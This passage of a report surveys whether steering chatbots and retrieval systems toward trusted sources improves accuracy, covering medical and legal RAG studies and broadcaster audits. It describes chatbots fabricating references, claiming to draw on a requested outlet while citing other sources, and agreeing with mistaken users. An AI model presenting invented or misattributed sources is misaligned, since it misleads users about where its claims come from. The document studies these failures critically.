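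The next table uses invented values for c and s and keeps r at 0.95 and m at 0.4. For the open web, the sum is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 79%.

| Search | c | s | Right from passages | Right from memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | 0.95 | 0.85 | 77% | 2% | 79% |
| Small trusted set | 0.75 | 0.97 | 69% | 10% | 79% |
| Larger trusted set | 0.90 | 0.97 | 83% | 4% | 87% |

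The small trusted set does no better than the open web, because the questions it has no passage for cancel the gain from better passages. With these values, a trusted set needs coverage of about 74% to match the open web. A developer who has already excluded the bad sites may therefore gain more from adding good ones than from restricting the list further.

The small set's 79% also includes ten percentage points from questions where the search found nothing and the model guessed or remembered the right answer. If the model declined to answer those questions, then out of every 100 questions it would get 77 right and 18 wrong and decline 5 with the open web, and get 69 right and 6 wrong and decline 25 with the small set. The small set would give 8 fewer right answers than the open web, but only a third as many wrong ones.

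In this formula, the model answers correctly with probability s × r once the search has found a passage, so the passage improves on memory only if s × r is greater than m. For the trusted sets, s × r is about 92%, so a model that already answers 95% of the questions on a topic correctly from memory would do slightly worse with these passages.

A model can sometimes recognise a wrong passage and ignore it, which the formula doesn't allow for. Experiments with medical questions also suggest that a failed search can do harm, whereas the formula assumes it does none.

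### The same model with different collections

*Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) kept the model fixed and changed the collection it searched. Its benchmark, MIRAGE, has 7,663 multiple-choice questions from five existing sets, three based on medical exams and two on research findings. GPT-3.5 answered them either with no documents or with 32 passages retrieved from PubMed abstracts, 18 medical textbooks, StatPearls (reference articles for clinicians), Wikipedia, or all four together.

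The table shows the average over all five sets and the results for MedQA and the two research sets, PubMedQA and BioASQ.

| Collection | Average | MedQA | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 65.0% | 36.0% | 74.3% |
| PubMed | 69.7% | 64.7% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| Textbooks | 57.7% | 66.1% | 30.4% | 60.7% |
| StatPearls | 56.6% | 65.1% | 30.6% | 59.7% |
| Wikipedia | 59.1% | 65.0% | 31.0% | 72.0% |
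| All four | 71.6% | 66.6% | 67.4% | 90.3% |

The medical textbooks gave a lower average than Wikipedia, even though most doctors would trust a textbook more. This is because the answers to the research questions are in PubMed abstracts, and a textbook rarely reports the result of a particular study.

On BioASQ's yes-or-no questions, GPT-3.5 did almost 15 points worse with StatPearls, a reputable collection that lacked the answers, than with no documents. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar loss on exam questions when they supplied only a few passages, and they think the passages can make it harder for a model to use what it already knows. So the m in the formula should be the model's accuracy after reading irrelevant text. If StatPearls contained almost none of the BioASQ answers, that accuracy was about 60%, compared with 74% from memory alone.

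The largest and least selective of the four collections did best. None of the four contained forum posts or deliberate falsehoods, so the open web wouldn't necessarily do better still. Because the collections' passages were probably right most of the time, the experiment is much better evidence about coverage than about the benefit of excluding bad sources.

The search algorithm also affected accuracy. With PubMed as the only collection, GPT-3.5's score on PubMedQA ranged from 54.8% to 69.0%, depending on the algorithm. If the software ranks the right abstract too low, the model never receives it, just as if the abstract were missing from the collection.

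Extra passages could also make the right one harder to use. On PubMedQA, the search put the right abstract first for 79.6% of questions, and accuracy fell as the researchers added more passages after it. Accuracy also tended to be lower when the right abstract was in the middle of the list than near either end. A search that returns a few well-chosen passages can therefore raise r and save space.

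With all four collections, GPT-4's average rose from 73.4% to 80.0%, but the whole gain came from the research questions. On the three exam sets its score fell by 1 to 3 points, while GPT-3.5 improved on all three with the same search system. This fits the formula, since GPT-4 could already answer more of the exam questions without a search, so there were more correct answers that a search could turn into wrong ones. Today's models can answer even more on their own, so a trusted medical collection would probably add little to their performance on standard exam questions and help mainly with recent or obscure findings.

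### Letting software judge the sources

Somebody has to decide which sites belong on an allowlist, and few people can judge hundreds of them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that estimates the reliability of sources by comparing them with one another.

The system first gives a model a set of test questions. The model answers each question several times, using documents from a different source each time. Software takes the most common answer as correct and counts how often each source agrees with it. It then gives each source a weight:

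weight = N × (share of the source's answers that match the vote) − 1

N is the number of sources. The software keeps repeating the vote with the new weights and recalculating them until they settle. When a user asks a new question, the system goes through the sources from the most reliable to the least until four have supplied an answer, then picks the answer with the greatest total weight.

In one example, the question was when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. Two of six sources gave November 2018 (estimated reliability 0.26 and 0.32), and one gave November 2017 (0.89). A simple majority vote would have chosen 2018, but the weights favored 2017, the correct answer, by 4.34 to 1.48 (0.56 + 0.92). The other three sources had no answer, including the one with the highest estimated reliability, so a system restricted to that source would not have found the date.

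To test the system, Hwang and colleagues simulated nine sources, each with documents on about 60% of the questions. Some sources were right 90% of the time and the others 10%. The table shows how often Llama3-8B answered questions from Natural Questions correctly. Without documents, it scored 25.3%.

| Unreliable sources, out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
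| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% |

With one unreliable source, weighting the votes worked no better than a simple vote. Voting beat ordinary retrieval, though the voting systems also read more passages. With seven unreliable sources, weighting improved the results greatly, and the system did as well as a version that was given each source's true reliability.

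The vote could identify two good sources among seven bad ones because each bad source picked at random from nine wrong answers, so the bad sources seldom agreed with one another. Many websites repeat the same myth, however, and this system would give them high weights because they agree. In Krestnikov's training experiments, models likewise filtered out scattered errors better than consistent ones.

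In a smaller test with real sources, the system checked claims by two politicians and an account on X against Google News. It estimated their reliability at 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, while human fact-checking gave 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. These results are encouraging for news, but Hwang and colleagues warn that specialized topics have fewer sources to compare. A reliable account could also suddenly start spreading falsehoods, for example after a hack.

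Choosing sources by reliability alone worked poorly. In a simulation with 1,000 sources, GPT-4o-mini scored 68.9% when the system used the four most reliable sources, whether or not they had relevant documents, and 76.8% when the system skipped sources without any. If each source covered 60% of the questions, all four would lack the answer only 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the time, so missing answers can't explain the whole difference. The system probably also lost accuracy because it had fewer answers to compare. When the model misreads one passage, correct answers from three others can outweigh the mistake, and the formula doesn't include this benefit.

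### Closed collections for lawyers

Some companies sell chatbots that search only a professional collection. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its product Lexis+ AI. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims by putting 202 preregistered legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

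Lawyers on the team checked each answer and its citations by hand. They counted an answer as accurate if it was correct and its sources supported it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
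| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% |

Westlaw's tool hallucinated in a third of its answers, and the other two did so in a little over a sixth each. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without search, so searching a legal collection probably helped. But LexisNexis's promise was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

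Ask Practical Law AI is a clear example of low coverage. It searched only guides written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not the cases and statutes themselves, and Magesh and colleagues attribute its many incomplete answers to this. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations, whereas the small trusted set in the invented example led to few mistakes when the search found something. Trusted documents evidently don't guarantee a high s × r when the questions are hard.

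The researchers also looked for the causes of each tool's hallucinations. The table matches each cause to the closest term in the formula. The shares can add up to more than 100% because one answer can have several causes.

| Cause | Closest term | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best documents | c | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Document didn't apply | s | 38% | 23% | 34% |
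| Faulty reasoning from the documents | r | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | None | 6% | 0% | 3% |

When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", a different concept with a similar name. The right material may well have been in the collection, so a better search could have fixed the error without changing the permitted sources.

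Documents that don't apply to the question are harder to exclude. For a question about a deadline in bankruptcy court, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in tax court. The case was real and came from a respected database, so no domain filter would have removed it. Court decisions also stay in legal databases after a higher court overrules them. In law, s therefore has to mean that a passage is right for the question and the court, and is still current.

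A system could retrieve good documents and still give an answer that contradicted them. Asked when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases, Ask Practical Law AI answered as if the standard were still in force, although the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the change, and one had "Overturning" in its title.

Westlaw's tool had the largest share of reasoning errors, although its search results often seemed relevant. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers contain more statements that could be wrong. If a model gets each statement right 97% of the time, an answer with five statements has about an 86% chance of being entirely right, and an answer with ten has about a 74% chance.

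Magesh and colleagues couldn't see exactly which text each tool had passed to its model, so their list of causes includes some guesswork. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool shortly afterwards, so the error rates are out of date. But a tool with a newer model would still have to find the right document, check that it applies and read it correctly.

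### Answers from outside the permitted sources

A filter controls what enters the prompt, but the model can still use what it learned in training. Leakage occurs when the model adds a remembered fact to an answer based on permitted documents. The reader may then assume that the fact came from those documents.

Hwang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B irrelevant documents for questions from TriviaQA and told it to say "I don't know" if the documents contained nothing relevant. It did so only 51% of the time. It gave the correct answer in 26% of cases and a made-up one in 23%, and neither kind of answer could have come from the documents.

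Leakage from the model's memory was much rarer when the documents contained an answer. When the documents were false, the model repeated their answer 76% of the time and gave the correct one only 5% of the time. A developer therefore can't count on the model's memory to correct a bad source, even though the model draws on that memory when the documents contain no answer.

A narrow allowlist leaves more questions without a relevant passage. In the invented example, the small trusted set had no passage for a quarter of the questions. If a model answered from memory in such cases as often as Llama3-8B did, it would do so for about 12% of all questions, and nearly half of those answers would be wrong. Users would get these answers from a product that claims to search only trusted sources.

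Newer models also have trouble keeping to a document. For the grounding test from Cheng and colleagues, people wrote requests about long documents, such as to summarize them, rewrite them or answer questions about them. They avoided requests that needed mathematics or expert knowledge, so the main difficulty is staying with the text. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on this test, compared with 76.4% on closed-book questions and 83.8% on questions with a search tool. It had the highest overall score of the 15 models that Google DeepMind (2025) ranked.

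The three tests use different questions and marking, so these scores don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was better at searching than at reading. The grounding score counts misreadings as well as leakage, and companies have released stronger models since. Still, the leading model in that ranking often failed to keep a long answer within the document it was given. Its improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro was also uneven. Google DeepMind reports 55% fewer errors on the search test and 35% fewer on the closed-book test, but its summary of the largest gains gives no figure for grounding.

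Developers can check for leakage after the model has answered. Hwang and colleagues used a second program that scored how well the documents supported each answer and replaced unsupported answers with "I don't know". With irrelevant documents, the share of "I don't know" rose from 51% to 91%. The check removed 18 points of made-up answers, but also 22 points of correct ones. With accurate documents, correct answers fell only from 96% to 94%.

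When the documents were false, the check only reduced how often the model gave the false answer from 76% to 71%, because the documents supported that answer. A developer who wants true answers therefore needs to choose reliable sources as well as check that the model's answers are supported by them.

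## Audits of public chatbots asked for reputable sources

Most people who use ChatGPT or Gemini ask a question, perhaps with a request for good sources, and never write an allowlist. Doctors and journalists have tested chatbots in much the same way, by asking for references or a particular news outlet and then checking the citations by hand. These audits cover products that people use, but the auditors often can't see whether a chatbot searched the web, so they can seldom say why a citation is wrong.

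### "Please provide references"

In August 2025, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (*Trust, truth and transparency*, 2026) asked nine chatbots six patient questions about surgery, such as "What are the risks of gallbladder removal?" They asked each question twice, once alone and once followed by "Please provide references". The three researchers, all clinicians, rated the quality of each source from 1 to 5. They counted a reference as hallucinated if it was made up or irrelevant.

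The table gives averages without and with the request. The last column covers only answers to prompts that asked for references, because no chatbot hallucinated a reference without being asked for one.

| Chatbot | References per answer | Source quality | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0 → 12.3 | none → 2.39 | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT-5 Think | 10.7 → 14.3 | 4.48 → 4.49 | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 → 4.2 | none → 4.35 | 10% |
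| DeepSeek DeepThink | 0 → 4.7 | none → 4.37 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.3 → 11.0 | 3.48 → 3.74 | 0% |
| Grok 3 | 0 → 4.8 | none → 4.28 | 33.6% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2 → 15.3 | 3.18 → 3.72 | 0% |
| Perplexity Research | 31.0 → 46.0 | 3.78 → 4.28 | 0% |
| Perplexity Search | 9.3 → 17.7 | 3.90 → 3.86 | 0% |

Asking for reputable sources significantly increased the number of references from six of the nine chatbots, including four that had given none without the request. It significantly raised source quality only for Perplexity Research, and that result could easily be due to chance. Five chatbots had quality scores to compare, and if the request had no effect, five tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result 23% of the time.

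The prompt "Please provide references" also didn't specify reputable ones, and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were right. The study is therefore good evidence that asking for references produces them, but it didn't test whether asking for reputable ones makes an answer more accurate.

The hallucinations came only from the four chatbots that cited nothing until asked. The other five usually cited sources without being asked, probably because they had searched the web before answering. The request may have led some of the first four to write references from memory. The percentages are imprecise, though, since Grok 3 supplied only 29 references.

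Grok 3 and both DeepSeek chatbots hallucinated the most, even though they scored above 4 for source quality. ChatGPT-5 had the lowest quality score, but nearly all of its references were real. Over half of them were health portals, news sites or blogs, and it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. Some of the invented references looked excellent, with plausible article titles or non-existent Mayo Clinic web addresses, so someone who skimmed the lists for reputable names might well trust Grok 3 over ChatGPT-5.

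### Peer-reviewed references from memory

A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that doesn't exist. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) measured how often current chatbots produce them with search turned off. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked three chatbots for exactly ten peer-reviewed references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries, strokes and similar conditions. The prompt asked for references published in 2020 or later, from training data alone, and told the chatbots not to fabricate anything.

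Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which chatbot had written them. In the table, a serious error is a wrong title, author, journal or year, or a fabricated reference.

| Chatbot | Any error | Serious error | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 66% | 50% |

The prompt included requests for both reputable sources and honesty, but half of Grok-4's references didn't exist. The request for honesty may have helped somewhat, but every prompt included it, so there is nothing to compare with. Asking for exactly ten references probably made matters worse, because a model that can recall only four suitable papers has to make up six more to comply. References are also hard to recall because details such as page numbers follow no pattern.

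Results varied widely by topic. Grok-4 made no errors in its ten references on dangerous pressure inside the skull, but got all ten wrong on brain monitoring. GPT-5.3 fabricated seven of its ten references on pressure inside the skull and none on cooling patients to protect the brain. Each chatbot got only one attempt per topic, so these results are weak evidence about the topics themselves. But they show that a user who judges a chatbot by a single trial can be badly misled.

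A missing identifier, which would link a reference to a database, is a partial warning that the reference may be fabricated. In the study, 54% of fabricated references lacked one, compared with 26% of the others. But DeepSeek-V3 gave identifiers for all eight references it fabricated, and three of the study's 85 fabricated references had identifiers that worked.

An older test used wording much closer to the consumer guides. Schwartzman, Shaath and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT is an Unreliable Source of Peer-Reviewed Information*, put 33 common questions about knee and hip replacement to ChatGPT-3.5, which had no web access. They began with the instruction "Utilizing only peer-reviewed literature". ChatGPT cited 109 sources, and only 39 of them, or 36%, matched a real publication in every detail. (A single wrong detail was enough to fail, so some of the other 70 may have been real papers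 with a mistake in the citation.)

The answers were much better than the references. Surgeons gave them an average of 4.4 out of 6 for accuracy, between "more correct than incorrect" and "nearly all correct". The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that ChatGPT had learned the correct information from other sources and then made up a reference to satisfy the request. We would expect this from a model that can't filter its memory by source.

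The surgeons knew they were rating ChatGPT and had no set text to compare its answers with, so the 4.4 is only a rough guide. They also did not rate answers to the same questions asked without the instruction, so nobody can tell whether the instruction improved the medical advice, worsened it or had no effect. Schwartzman and colleagues call for that comparison.

### When the chatbot can search

Web search should reduce fabrication, because the chatbot can copy a reference from a page instead of reconstructing it. The best hint of this comes from Grok 4, which was tested in both recent medical studies. It gave roughly 180 references for the surgical questions with no hallucinations, but fabricated half of the 100 it wrote with search off.

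Search probably explains much of that gap, but the tasks also differed. The surgical prompts allowed any kind of reference, including web pages, while the neurocritical-care prompt required recent journal articles.

Chatbots can still fabricate references when they have access to web search. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from American orthopaedic guidelines into questions and asked for supporting references. Five medical students each put all 70 questions to ChatGPT-5, with web search available but not required. Of the 2,736 references it produced, about 7% were counted as fabricated, a category that also included works missing from PubMed, and only 49% were correct in all seven details the students checked.

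Many errors were mixtures of real works. ChatGPT sometimes merged the titles of two similar studies or gave a PubMed number that was one digit off. A careful reader could still find the intended article from some of these citations, so "not fully correct" ranges from citations that are inconvenient to trace to ones that can't be traced at all.

Correct references tended to appear together. Every reference was correct in 28 of the 350 responses, or 8%. If each reference had an independent 49% chance of being correct, a typical response with eight references would be free of errors only 0.49⁸, or about 0.3%, of the time. ChatGPT may have searched before some answers and relied on memory for others, but the students had no record of when it searched. Some subjects may also have been harder. None of the responses about hip dysplasia in children had a fully correct list.

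A correct reference can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. Bernstein and colleagues didn't check for this, so they describe their 49% as an upper limit on the share of reliable citations.

### Better sources, but not clearly better answers

In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) checked the answers, how reputable the sources were and whether the sources supported the claims. They asked ChatGPT-4o 61 questions in December 2024 and asked ChatGPT-5.6 Luna the same questions in August 2026. After each answer they asked, "Can you provide references for this information?" Two urologists compared the answers with the European guidelines current at the time.

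| Measure | December 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate answers | 86.9% | 93.4% |
| High-quality sources | 77.4% | 96.9% |
| Sources that fully supported the claims | 80.1% | 86.4% |
| Sources that didn't support the claims at all | 0% | 2.6% |

The audit found no fabricated references, and the share of high-quality sources rose by almost 20 percentage points. The change in accuracy was much less certain. Four answers became fully accurate and none got worse. This could be chance, because four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight if answers were equally likely to improve or decline. Accuracy also had little room to improve, since 53 of the 61 answers were already fully accurate in 2024.

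Some of the unsupported citations were to reputable sources, so a user who checked only the sources' names would not have caught them. ChatGPT cited an FDA page about the regulation of reproductive tissue to support advice on where to find a sperm bank. It also cited a comparison of two doses of radiotherapy as if it had compared radiotherapy with monitoring alone.

The request for references came after these answers, so it couldn't have affected their accuracy. The two tests also used different models, and ChatGPT may have searched differently each time. The study therefore doesn't measure the effect of a source instruction, but it shows that a chatbot's citations can improve sharply while its accuracy changes much less, by an amount hard to distinguish from chance.

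### Asking for a particular news outlet

Broadcasters have run the largest audits in which chatbots are actually told which sources to use. In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. According to the news industry publication Press Gazette, the BBC asked the chatbots to use BBC News sources where possible and temporarily lifted its block on their access to its websites.

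BBC journalists judged that 51% of the answers had significant problems. Advanced Television reports that 19% of the answers that cited the BBC introduced factual errors, and that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article. In these cases, the chatbots cited the source the user wanted but misreported its content.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then worked with the BBC to repeat the exercise on a larger scale. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free versions of the same four chatbots 30 shared questions. Every question began with a request to use that broadcaster's sources, as in "Use NPR sources where possible. Why did the US bomb Yemen?"

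Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%, a significant sourcing problem in 31%, and a significant accuracy problem, including inaccurate quotations, in 20%. The factual errors in the next table exclude inaccurate quotations, which the journalists rated separately.

| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual errors |
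|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Of the four chatbots, Gemini had by far the worst sourcing but the fewest answers with significant factual errors. This is partly because 42% of its answers contained no link to a specific page, which the journalists counted as a sourcing problem even if the answer was true. However, a fifth of its answers that contained a direct quotation had a significant problem with the quotation. A user who judged the chatbots' basic facts by their citations would have wrongly ranked Gemini last.

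Even among answers that used or mentioned the requested broadcaster, 15% significantly misrepresented its content. Some errors came from choosing an unsuitable item from a good outlet. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" based on a BBC article from 2006. Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk with jokes from a satirical segment on Radio France. Asking for BBC or Radio France sources doesn't exclude either item, because each came from the requested broadcaster.

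Other errors came from old information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster that Francis was still pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. The chatbots did worst on changing stories, such as the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, and best on stable facts, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

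The chatbots had improved since the first test. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with an accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. However, the later questions were probably easier, because the broadcasters had to choose them further in advance and so fewer were about breaking news. Another difference is that the BBC used paid versions of some chatbots in the first test.

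The EBU press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) said the organization was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a newer, somewhat encouraging test of a different task, using questions that NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard built around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Because the test concerns resistance to falsehoods, a chatbot that did well on it could still misquote the BBC.

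An earlier audit tested the reverse task, finding the source of a given quotation. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ChatGPT's search function 200 quotations from 20 publishers. The Decoder's *ChatGPT search provides inaccurate sources even for OpenAI partner publishers* reports that ChatGPT gave wrong or partly wrong source information in 153 cases. Only seven answers indicated that it couldn't find a source. For one *New York Times* article, it linked to a website that had copied the whole text. The test is now mainly of historical interest, but copied articles are still a problem for anyone who asks for an original source.

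### Following the instruction in words only

The broadcasters' prompts also give some idea of whether chatbots follow instructions about sources. The prompts said "where possible", which allowed chatbots to cite other outlets too, and the journalists didn't mark answers down for doing so. But the journalists rated answers on one question only if they used or referred to the requested broadcaster. Those ratings imply that about 68% of ChatGPT's answers did so, compared with 82% of Copilot's and Gemini's and 89% of Perplexity's.

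These figures may overstate compliance because they count any mention of a broadcaster, and Gemini often mentioned one without using its content. The journalists found false or uncheckable claims about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers, compared with at most 4% for any other chatbot. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini listed the main factors "according to CBC News" but gave five sources, none of them from CBC. An answer it gave NPR attributed its information to NPR but listed 11 sources from elsewhere.

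The EBU suspects that the instruction itself may have caused this, and that Gemini followed it in its wording but not in its choice of sources. This is plausible, because Gemini named the outlet that each prompt requested. If the EBU is right, the instruction made these answers worse, because the words "according to CBC News" gave readers less reason to be careful.

The other chatbots complied only superficially, in different ways. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three of them. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. When told to use the Finnish broadcaster Yle, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle for a statement about the pope.

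Sometimes a chatbot wrongly said that it couldn't comply. ChatGPT told the German broadcaster ZDF that it had no information on the World Cup, and Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it had nothing on why people hate Tesla. Each broadcaster had covered the subject it asked about.

A chatbot can also correctly report that a source has no coverage and then treat that absence as a denial. Perplexity found nothing from a Georgian broadcaster about whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A narrow source instruction makes this mistake more likely because the named source may not have covered the question.

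Chatbots also can't always access the sources they're asked to use. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to its questions were Wikipedia pages. Radio-Canada's parent company was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time, which may have affected what ChatGPT would use. Users have no way of knowing about such limits. A chatbot that can't open the requested site has to rely on something else or decline, and the chatbots rarely declined. They refused only 17 of the study's 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions some broadcasters added.

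Some journalists needed several hours to check a single answer, and few users would do the same. The advice to ask for reputable sources and then open the links is sound, but checking those links is much more work than it seems.

### Audits without a control

Neither the broadcasters' audits nor the study of knee and hip replacement included answers given without a source instruction. They can therefore show that such an instruction doesn't guarantee accuracy, but not whether the chatbots would have made more mistakes without it.

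The broadcasters could have added a control at little extra cost by leaving the request out of half of their prompts. For two groups of n answers with an error rate of about p, chance will usually hide any difference smaller than:

smallest visible difference ≈ 2 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

With an error rate of 20% and about 1,350 answers in each group, a difference between the groups must be at least 3 percentage points to be statistically significant. With 61 answers in each group, as in a typical medical audit, it must be about 14 points. Asking the same questions in both groups would lower these figures somewhat. In the 2023 experiments without search, the instructions to use Wikipedia changed ChatGPT's accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. If the effect in today's chatbots is similar, even an audit as large as the EBU's would probably not detect it.

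A plain question may not be a clean control either. A chatbot's system prompt, which users may not see, can already include an instruction to use reliable sources, much as the prompt in OpenAI's semaglutide example does. A user's request would then mostly repeat that instruction. This could be one reason why ChatGPT-5 Think's sources scored 4.48 without a request for references and 4.49 with one, although scores that high also had little room to rise.

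Finally, the products change faster than audits of them are published. The study of knee and hip replacement came out in January 2025 but used answers from November 2023. The EBU's journalists tested ChatGPT when its free version ran on GPT-4o. By the time they published their results in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced that model with GPT-5.
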